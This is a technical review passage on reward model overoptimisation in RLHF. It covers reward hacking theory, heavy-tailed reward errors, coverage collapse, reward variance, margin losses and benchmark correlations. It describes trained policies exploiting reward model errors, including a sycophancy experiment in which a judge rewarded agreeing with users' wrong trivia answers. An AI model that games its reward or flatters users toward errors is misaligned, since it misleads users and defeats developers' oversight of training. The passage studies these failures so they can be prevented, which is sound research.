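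In a second experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before training and would be 37.7% after training against the judge. With 256 labels on the reference policy's answers, the error rate stayed above 33%, but with 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope, it fell to 2.1%. The experiment is a clean test of the sampling theory because the researchers calculated the trained policy exactly. However, it had only 58 questions with two possible answers each, so a developer could have labelled all 116 answers directly, and real tasks have no such list of answers.

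The envelope is optimal only if the true reward is close enough to the judge's, and developers usually can't check whether it is. If the judge severely underrates an excellent answer, an expert is unlikely to see that answer from either the judge's own policy or the envelope.

Because fresh labels cost money, some methods try to update the reward model without them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal state, which changes as the policy does. During training, they repeatedly train part of the reward model on pairs in which its highest-scoring answer is treated as the winner and its lowest-scoring answer as the loser. On AlpacaEval 2, their method raised the win rate by 5 to 8 points over the same reinforcement learning method with a fixed reward model.

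The improvement may be real, but the method adds no new information about what people prefer. In the one-in-10,000 example, it would pick the overrated answer as the winner and raise its score further. The method's theorem bounds the reward error by a sum of two terms, and using the policy's internal state reduces only the first. The second term grows as the policy's distribution shifts, and it is the same as for an ordinary reward model.

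### Losing the best answer during training

A policy can also get stuck when the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called coverage collapse. "Coverage" here means how often the policy gives the best answer, measured by the average number of samples needed to see that answer once. It does not refer to labelled data or errors in a reward model.

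Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO. For a single prompt with a separate adjustable number for each answer, each step raises or lowers that number in proportion to

π(y) × (reward of y − the policy's average reward).

Common answers therefore get a bigger push than rare ones. Suppose the policy gives the best answer, worth 1, 20% of the time, a good answer, worth 0.9, 60% of the time, and a worthless one the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.74. The push is 0.096 for the good answer and 0.052 for the best one, so the best answer becomes less likely relative to the good one, even though training uses its exact reward.

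Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the best answer becomes rare during training even though the average reward rises throughout. The starting policy gives the best answer at least one time in six. For training to end within ε of the highest possible reward, that answer must at some stage become so rare that the number of samples needed to see it grows exponentially with 1/√ε. It then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so random sampling is not the cause.

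The KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak to let the policy come within ε of the best reward, and a weak penalty starts to raise the probability of the best answer only after that probability has fallen almost to zero. The paper proposes using a strong penalty and repeatedly replacing the reference policy with the latest version of the trained one. Each stage makes a small, safe improvement, and together the stages can still reach the best policy. For several algorithms related to PPO, on models with fixed features, the paper proves that the number of samples and steps this method needs in total depends on how often the starting policy gives the best answer.

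With a learned reward, this remedy works against the remedy for reward error. Each stage multiplies an answer's weight by exp(r/β), so if each stage runs to its optimum, five stages at β = 0.5 end at the same policy as one stage at β = 0.1. In the one-in-10,000 example, the first stage raises the overrated answer to only 0.07% of the output, and each later stage allows the same ratio to its own reference policy. After the fifth stage, the answer makes up 69% of the output, and C, measured against the human-labelled data, is back at 69.

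## Accurate reward models that still lead to bad policies

A reward model can have low error on its data distribution while the policy trained on it has high regret. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues call this an error–regret mismatch. They prove that, for a given data distribution, sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the distribution, and they also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic distributions allow a mismatch.

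### When a low average error is enough

The case of one prompt with a finite list of answers shows how both can be true. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the labelled answers. The greedy policy always gives answer a, which has the highest learned reward, while answer b has the highest true reward. Since a scores at least as high as b,

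regret ≤ error on a + error on b ≤ ε / D_min,

where D_min is the share of the data that the rarest answer makes up. If that share is 10%, an average error of 0.01 limits the regret to 0.1. So for any data distribution that includes every answer, some error is low enough to meet any regret target.

If the error limit is fixed at 0.01 before the data distribution is chosen, a reward model can meet it and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and an answer worth 0 makes up 0.5% of the data. A reward model that gives the bad answer 1.1 and scores everything else correctly has an average error of only 0.0055, but the greedy policy picks the bad answer and has a regret of 1. The same failure can occur under any stricter limit above zero if the bad answer is rare enough. So no limit above zero is safe for every distribution, although each distribution that includes all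 the answers has its own safe limit.

With enough bad answers, a reward model can meet a given error limit and still lead to a bad policy, whatever the data distribution. If more than 100 answers are worth 0, at least one of them must make up less than 1% of the data, and a reward model can rank that answer first with an average error below 0.01. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10⁵⁹⁹ sequences of 133 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. For the inequality to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

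Best-of-N selection has the same weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* constructs a problem in which best-of-N's regret is at least about 0.17 × √N times the root-mean-square reward error. With an error of 0.05 and N = 1,000, that is 0.27. The reward-shift bound also grows like √N for best-of-N, and this example shows that the growth isn't just the result of a loose proof. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound that depends on the largest reward error instead of the average. A rare mistake counts fully in this bound, but developers can't measure the largest error over all possible answers.

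### What a KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with regularised training. The KL penalty makes the mismatch harder to produce, because the learned reward of a bad answer now has to make up for how rarely the reference policy gives it. Suppose the labelled answers come from the reference policy, the bad answer has probability p and a true reward of 0, and every other answer correctly scores 1. To take over half the trained policy's output, the bad answer needs a score of about

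1 + β log(1/p).

At β = 1, the required score is 7.9 for an answer that appears once in 1,000 samples and 14.8 for one that appears once in a million. The corresponding average errors are 0.0079 and 0.000015. As an answer gets rarer, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the answer's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability p. So for any β and any average error above zero, a rare enough answer can dominate the trained policy's output.

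This argument holds only if the learned rewards have no upper limit, because the KL penalty caps how much more likely any answer can become when rewards are bounded.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The tail of a reward model's error distribution determines how often the model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

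Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. With a standard deviation of 1, an error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million answers. Errors that follow a power law are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Their standard deviation is smaller, at 0.87, but they exceed 5 once in 125 answers and 100 once in a million.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's learned rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average learned reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction picks a threshold t and raises the probability of answers that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant. It keeps the relative probabilities the same within the group above t and within the group below it. The extra answers are rare, but each adds at least about t to the total, so the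 average rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log(c / (t × P(reward > t))).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this goes to zero as t rises. The table applies the construction to the power law with c = 10 and sets every true reward to 0, so that the learned reward is all error.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | KL divergence | Gain in learned reward | Largest gain at the same KL with normal errors | Coverage coefficient C |
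|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 | 0.55 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 15.0 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10,000 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999% of the time. If true rewards varied within a modest range, their average would hardly change, whatever the rare answers were. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any light-tailed true reward, the gain in true reward goes to zero as the KL divergence does. This part of the argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

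The theorem also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can produce any distribution over texts if it chooses each next token with the right probability.

Training may not find these policies, even though they exist. With a heavy-tailed learned reward, Z(x) is infinite at every β, so the formula for the best policy no longer applies and the outcome depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, which could allow the true reward to rise as well. They expect failure when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a target, but they give only an informal argument for this.

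In the table, C rises while the KL divergence falls, so limiting C would rule these policies out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergences. The KL divergence is a limiting case of this family, and the order-2 divergence equals 2 log C. A fixed Rényi divergence puts a finite limit on the reward when its tails fall like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. In the paper's experiments, which included rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced extreme scores and kept the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

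### Light tails and bounded rewards

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward then grows without limit as β goes to zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Their proof assumes this growth, but it can be shown directly. The policy's weight exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and the true reward V is independent of the error X, so V shifts exactly as it would without errors. If V and X are both standard normal, for example, the average of each rises by 2 at β = 0.5, so half the gain in learned reward comes from true reward.

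This argument requires Z(x) to be finite at every β, which is a stricter condition than light tails. For example, errors that exceed t with probability e^(−t) are light-tailed, but they make Z(x) infinite when β is 1 or less.

Independence between the error and the true reward matters even more. In a counterexample from the paper, the true reward V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The errors are therefore light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. If a developer keeps only answers whose learned reward exceeds a threshold, then as the threshold rises, nearly all the answers kept have V between −1 and 1 and large errors, and their average true reward approaches 1. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but among answers with V in that range, those with V near 1 are the most likely to pass.)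 With independent normal errors, the average would keep rising.

The same kind of selection also fails when errors are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent. Under some further conditions on the two tails, the average true reward of the answers that pass falls back to the reference policy's average, because a very high total almost always comes from a huge error.

Bounded rewards rule out the pattern in the table. If learned rewards lie between 0 and R, their average can't rise by more than R × √(KL/2), which is 0.1R at a KL divergence of 0.02. Overoptimisation is still possible at larger divergences, as in the one-in-10,000 example, where every score was 0 or 1. Clipping rewards to bound them can also do harm if the true reward is heavy-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if developers clipped its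 profits.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured how two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, which are more like what a policy writes. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense.

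Sampling can't reach the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The heavy-tailed theorem instead requires that a policy can reach huge scores with little KL divergence.

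The evidence favours light tails for these two models, but the researchers measured learned rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely but not certain. The search also covered a tiny part of the space, and another reward model could have heavier tails. Light tails don't explain why earlier experiments found overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect it happened because the errors depend on the true reward, as in their counterexample.

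### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how fast the true reward rises during training, focusing on reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. This variance equals half the average squared reward gap between two answers sampled from the policy.

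REINFORCE barely changes a policy when the answers it is likely to give all have rewards close to their average. Suppose a policy starts out giving two answers equally often, with one logit per answer and no KL penalty. If the reward gap is 1, the better answer reaches 90% of the output after 6.6 units of training time (steps times learning rate). If the gap is 0.01, it takes 664 units, even though the reward model orders the pair correctly in both cases.

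Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models trained in infinitely small steps with exact gradients. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is that of the learned reward under the starting policy. The limit applies to both the true and the learned reward, with or without a KL penalty. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The constant depends on answer length and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. That sensitivity could grow during training and offset some of the delay.

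The bound is conservative. Dividing every reward by 10 cuts the variance by a factor of 100, which raises the minimum training time it gives by a factor of 4.6, but without a KL penalty, training takes ten times as long.

Two further theorems assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. The first compares a perfectly accurate reward model with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the starting policy is likely to produce, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The inaccurate model scores one excellent answer far above the rest and orders all the others wrongly, so with 1,000 possible answers it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The true reward still rises quickly if the starting policy gives the excellent answer often enough.

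The second theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. Suppose answers A and B are both excellent, and one reward model gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that often writes A but almost never writes B learns quickly from the first model but very slowly from the second, which gives nearly all its answers the same score. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B but almost never writes A, even if both policies start with the same average true reward. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for both.

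Best-of-N selection involves no training, so none of this applies to it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of pairs sampled from the starting policy (a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model) and pairs from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept all answers in the same order but shrank the gaps between their rewards. The table shows the reward variance and accuracy after they put all the rewards on the same scale.

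| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
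| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the compressed reward improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. Policies trained on more accurate models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

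Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With only six models, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98.

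The results from the five trained models can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy on the policy's answers, because the models with higher variance were also more accurate on those answers. The evidence that variance matters in its own right comes mainly from the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues designed to have low variance. It shows convincingly that perfect accuracy isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence of how much variance matters among ordinary reward models.

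In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models, as the theory predicts. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

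### What this means for margins

Razin and colleagues suggest that training a reward model with a larger margin could raise the reward variance, but they didn't test this. How fast the policy improves depends on the reward gaps between its current answers, while a margin term acts on the labelled pairs. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which normalisation would cancel, didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments, perhaps because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient.

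Changing which pairs people label may work better. The reward model trained only on pairs of the policy's answers had twice the reward variance of the model trained on no such pairs, so the typical reward gap between two of the policy's answers was about 40% larger. Accuracy on those answers also rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, and neither gain required a margin term.

Wider reward gaps speed up learning whether or not the reward model ranks the answers correctly. In the example with two answers, a gap of 1 in favour of the worse answer leads the policy to choose that answer 90% of the time after the same 6.6 units of time. A margin term that widens both correct and incorrect gaps could therefore make the true reward rise faster at first and make overoptimisation start sooner.

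### Which assumptions hold for language models

These theorems describe worst cases, and reward model training doesn't place errors where they do the most harm. Policy training brings practice partly back towards the worst case by favouring overrated answers. Language models certainly have enough rare bad answers for a mismatch, but it's less certain that a reward model overrates one of them by enough, or that the policy will find it. A policy learns from answers it samples, so it is unlikely to discover an isolated answer with a probability of one in a trillion, though it may get there gradually if similar, more common answers are also overrated. Developers also often stop training early, whereas the mismatch argument assumes a fully optimised greedy policy.

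The heavy-tail assumption has the least support, given the measurements on two reward models. Low reward variance is more realistic, since developers can measure it for their own policy and the slowdown appeared in ordinary training with sampled gradients. However, the largest differences in training speed depend on rewards constructed for the proof.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a less pessimistic assumption, that the learned reward is a proxy correlated with the true one on the reference policy's answers. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with a policy whose true reward is lower than the reference policy's. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimises speed.

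Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and g as the gain in learned reward, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact minimum over all true rewards with that correlation, so no argument from correlation alone can guarantee more. For best-of-N with normally distributed learned rewards and r = 0.9, it guarantees a gain of 0.72 at N = 4 and 0.78 at N = 10, compared with 0.59 and 0.71 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. By N = 64, neither bound guarantees any gain. At r = 0.4, the value Liu and colleagues chose for their language model experiment, even the exact minimum guarantees no gain at N = 4.

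Their method trains the policy to maximise this minimum. In the language model experiment, the learned reward came from a model with 70 million parameters and the "true" reward from one with 8 billion. The method achieved a better worst-case reward than an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy. But the method needs r, which developers don't know, and an estimate of how much more common each answer has become. The error bound for that estimate shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

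Like the reward-shift bound, the guarantee no longer holds if the policy gives answers that the reference policy never would. Some of the trained policies did, and Liu and colleagues excluded those cases from their worst-case reward calculations and reported their frequency separately.

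## What tests off the training distribution have measured

Experiments are needed to show how often ordinary training runs into these problems. The claim that a margin term helps a reward model order pairs unlike its training data needs separate evidence from the claim that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

### Margins taken from the training batch

Qin and colleagues proposed their margin partly because reward models do poorly on the unfamiliar answers that a policy produces as it trains. At each step they calculate μ, the average reward gap over the pairs in the batch. A pair whose gap is below μ gets the margin loss with m = μ, and every other pair gets the plain loss. The slope of the loss therefore changes abruptly at μ. When μ is 1, the slope is 0.52 for a pair with a gap of 0.9 and 0.25 for a pair with a gap of 1.1. As training widens the gaps, μ rises too, so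 the target for pairs below it keeps rising.

They applied this to five language models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, and six preference datasets. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons with the plain loss, by a median of 0.7 points. The largest gain, 6.3 points, came from the smallest model on HH-RLHF, where the plain loss had reached only 58.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.4 points on average. Qin and colleagues report no repeated runs, and one test set has only 952 pairs, so accuracies measured on it have a sampling error of about 1.4 points. Even so, an improvement in all 30 comparisons is hard to attribute to chance.

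All the test pairs were held out from the datasets used for training, so the results don't show how the margin affects accuracy on unfamiliar data. Qin and colleagues also used their reward models for best-of-N selection, up to N = 256. Win rates peaked at N = 64 for one reward model and N = 8 for another, but they reported no comparison between models trained with and without the margin.

### APLOT's adaptive margin

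Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, did test on other datasets. They want pairs that are hard to tell apart to have larger margins. For a batch of N pairs, they calculate a cost for matching each chosen answer i with each rejected answer j, including rejected answers to other prompts:

cost(i, j) = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(score of i − score of j)).

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers, and γ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The cost is high when these representations are similar, and when the rejected answer scores close to the chosen one or above it. Li and colleagues use optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, to divide each chosen answer's weight among the rejected answers. An entropy term keeps that weight from going entirely to one rejected answer. The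 margin for pair i is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by its cost.

The formula doesn't fit this aim very well. Optimal transport gives more weight to matches with a low transport cost, but the rejected answer in a hard pair has a high one. For example, a rejected answer with a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen answer and a score 0.2 lower has a cost of 0.68. A rejected answer to another prompt, with a similarity of 0.5 and a score 1 lower, has a cost of 0.38. Before the adjustment that makes the weights add up correctly, the answer to the other prompt gets about 18 times as much weight. The margin can therefore depend mostly on answers to other prompts, and comparisons don't determine how scores for different prompts relate.

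The size of APLOT's margin is also puzzling. The weights for each chosen answer add up to 1/N, where N is the batch size, and no cost exceeds 1, so the margin can't exceed 0.008 for a batch of 128. That would change the slope of the loss by at most 0.002. PointMargin, a simpler version, adds up the costs without weights, which gives a margin of 64 for the same batch size if the average cost is 0.5. Both versions learned faster than the baselines in one experiment. The released code may scale the margins differently from the paper's formulas. If it doesn't, the margin is unlikely to explain APLOT's gains.

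For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The table gives percentage accuracy. Only the first test set comes from the same source as the training data. GRM+SFT adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss to regularise the network's internal representation.

| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
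|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| GRM+SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 66.8 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 73.2 |

(The paper gives APLOT's RewardBench average as 74.1, but its four category scores average 73.2.)

APLOT beats the plain loss by 5 points on familiar data and by 6 to 11 points on the other three test sets. The fixed margin's effect is much smaller and less consistent, from −0.5 to +1.9 points. However, Li and colleagues copied every baseline score from an earlier paper. The base model and the number of pairs match, but the sampled pairs, tuning and length of training may differ. Li and colleagues also report no repeated runs, and they compared values of γ on the test sets.

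Two other results in the paper come closer to a controlled comparison. In one, the reward models were trained on 20,000 pairs from Skywork's preference dataset, with 20% label noise, and tested on three datasets from other sources. Average accuracy was 72.4% with the plain loss, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 76.2% with APLOT. Nearly all of the fixed margin's improvement came from HHH-Alignment, and on Unified-Feedback the fixed margin scored 1.1 points lower than the plain loss. PosReg, a variant without a margin term, reached 75.1%, so APLOT led the best alternative by about one point.

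The other result used an 8-billion-parameter model and the Skywork data. APLOT scored 92.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 92.5 scored by Skywork's own reward model, which is the same size and uses the plain loss. On RM-Bench, which is harder and includes subtle errors and differences in style, APLOT scored higher, 71.7 to 70.1. Li and colleagues also continued training Skywork's model with their loss and report a RewardBench score of 94.4, although the four category scores average 93.4. Some of the improvement could come from the extra training.

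These results suggest that margins often add about a point of accuracy on familiar data. The larger gains on unfamiliar data depend mostly on copied baselines, and they shrink or disappear in more closely matched comparisons.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring what happens to true reward during optimisation would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. For each pair of answers, they labelled the one this "gold" model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

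They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

- Best-of-N: gain in gold reward = d(a − b × d).
- Reinforcement learning: gain in gold reward = d(a − b × log d).

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning point:

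| Method | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(a/b − 1) | b × exp(a/b − 1) | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1, at a KL divergence of 4, or N of about 147. Halving b would double the peak gain and move the peak to a KL divergence of 16, or N of about 24 million.

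Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its fit beyond N = 1,000 was a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N both to reach the peak and to pass it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

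The fall in gold reward also rules out the simplest explanation of overoptimisation, independent normal errors, because the gold reward would then keep rising.

More data and larger reward models both raised the gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped considerably, but making four passes over the same data made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

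They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs do equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. That would support using held-out performance to choose between reward models. But these models all had the same architecture, loss function and data source, so the finding may not extend to models trained with different margins.

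*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length during training changed the win-rate curve but did not prevent overoptimisation.

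### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A share p of all answers is suitable for any given prompt. After M comparisons, the gain in true reward for any policy is at most

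s × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

The logarithm comes from a limit on how many answers the labels can cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is about s√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The KL divergence also limits the gain, because picking the best of N answers requires a divergence of about log N. Aouad and colleagues show that some datasets and policies come within a constant factor of this bound, and they recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM). Under that rule, collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the recommended divergence by only 2.3 units.

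The theory explains diminishing returns better than it explains overoptimisation. Its proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses a learned reward equal to the average true reward given the labels. The learned and true rewards then have the same average under every policy, so the true reward levels off but never falls.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the results don't distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas for that model. They slightly favour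 √(log M) for the larger models. With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed a third of the labels, the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation.

The results are good evidence that the returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation that labels provide no information about answers outside the comparisons. Every test answer was outside the comparisons, so all the improvement came from the reward model's ability to generalise. The experiments used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, so they did not train a policy. Finding the peak also required the gold reward.

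### Does accuracy on a benchmark predict a better policy?

The relationship is strongest for best-of-N. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that scored higher on its benchmark selected better answers to coding and mathematics problems. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger test. Its benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

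Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. The models covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The result shows that RewardBench 2 separates poor reward models from good ones, but it is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose between two good ones.

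One part of the benchmark measures something close to what a margin term is supposed to improve. For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant doesn't improve this score. The score was less closely related to the best-of-N results, partly because none of the seven tasks tests this ability directly.

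Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But when the reward model came from the same family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved.

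In RewardBench 2's PPO experiments, even a reward model with a top benchmark score often failed to improve the policy when the two started from different versions of the language model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts didn't match those used for PPO. RewardBench 2 recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own policy model instead of using the finished reward model. These experiments don't show what happens as training continues, because the paper reports the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A reward model that leads to early overoptimisation could therefore look as good as one that stays reliable for much longer.

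Other studies have found negative relationships between benchmark scores and results after policy training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF. Accuracy varies less among top models, so other differences matter more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the increase in true reward from policy training. Accuracy on the prompts used for policy training predicted that increase much better, as the theory suggests.

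Benchmarks with one correct answer also miss differences between people. Suppose half of users prefer a brief answer and half prefer a detailed one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can satisfy only half of them, and a constant margin doesn't help, because the best reward gap for an even split is still zero. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Some of that advantage may come from judging the policies by personal criteria too.

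### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Margins in DPO act on its implicit reward, and there is evidence that this reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two after training on the same preference data. The comparison used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, three training datasets and three random seeds. The researchers tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets.

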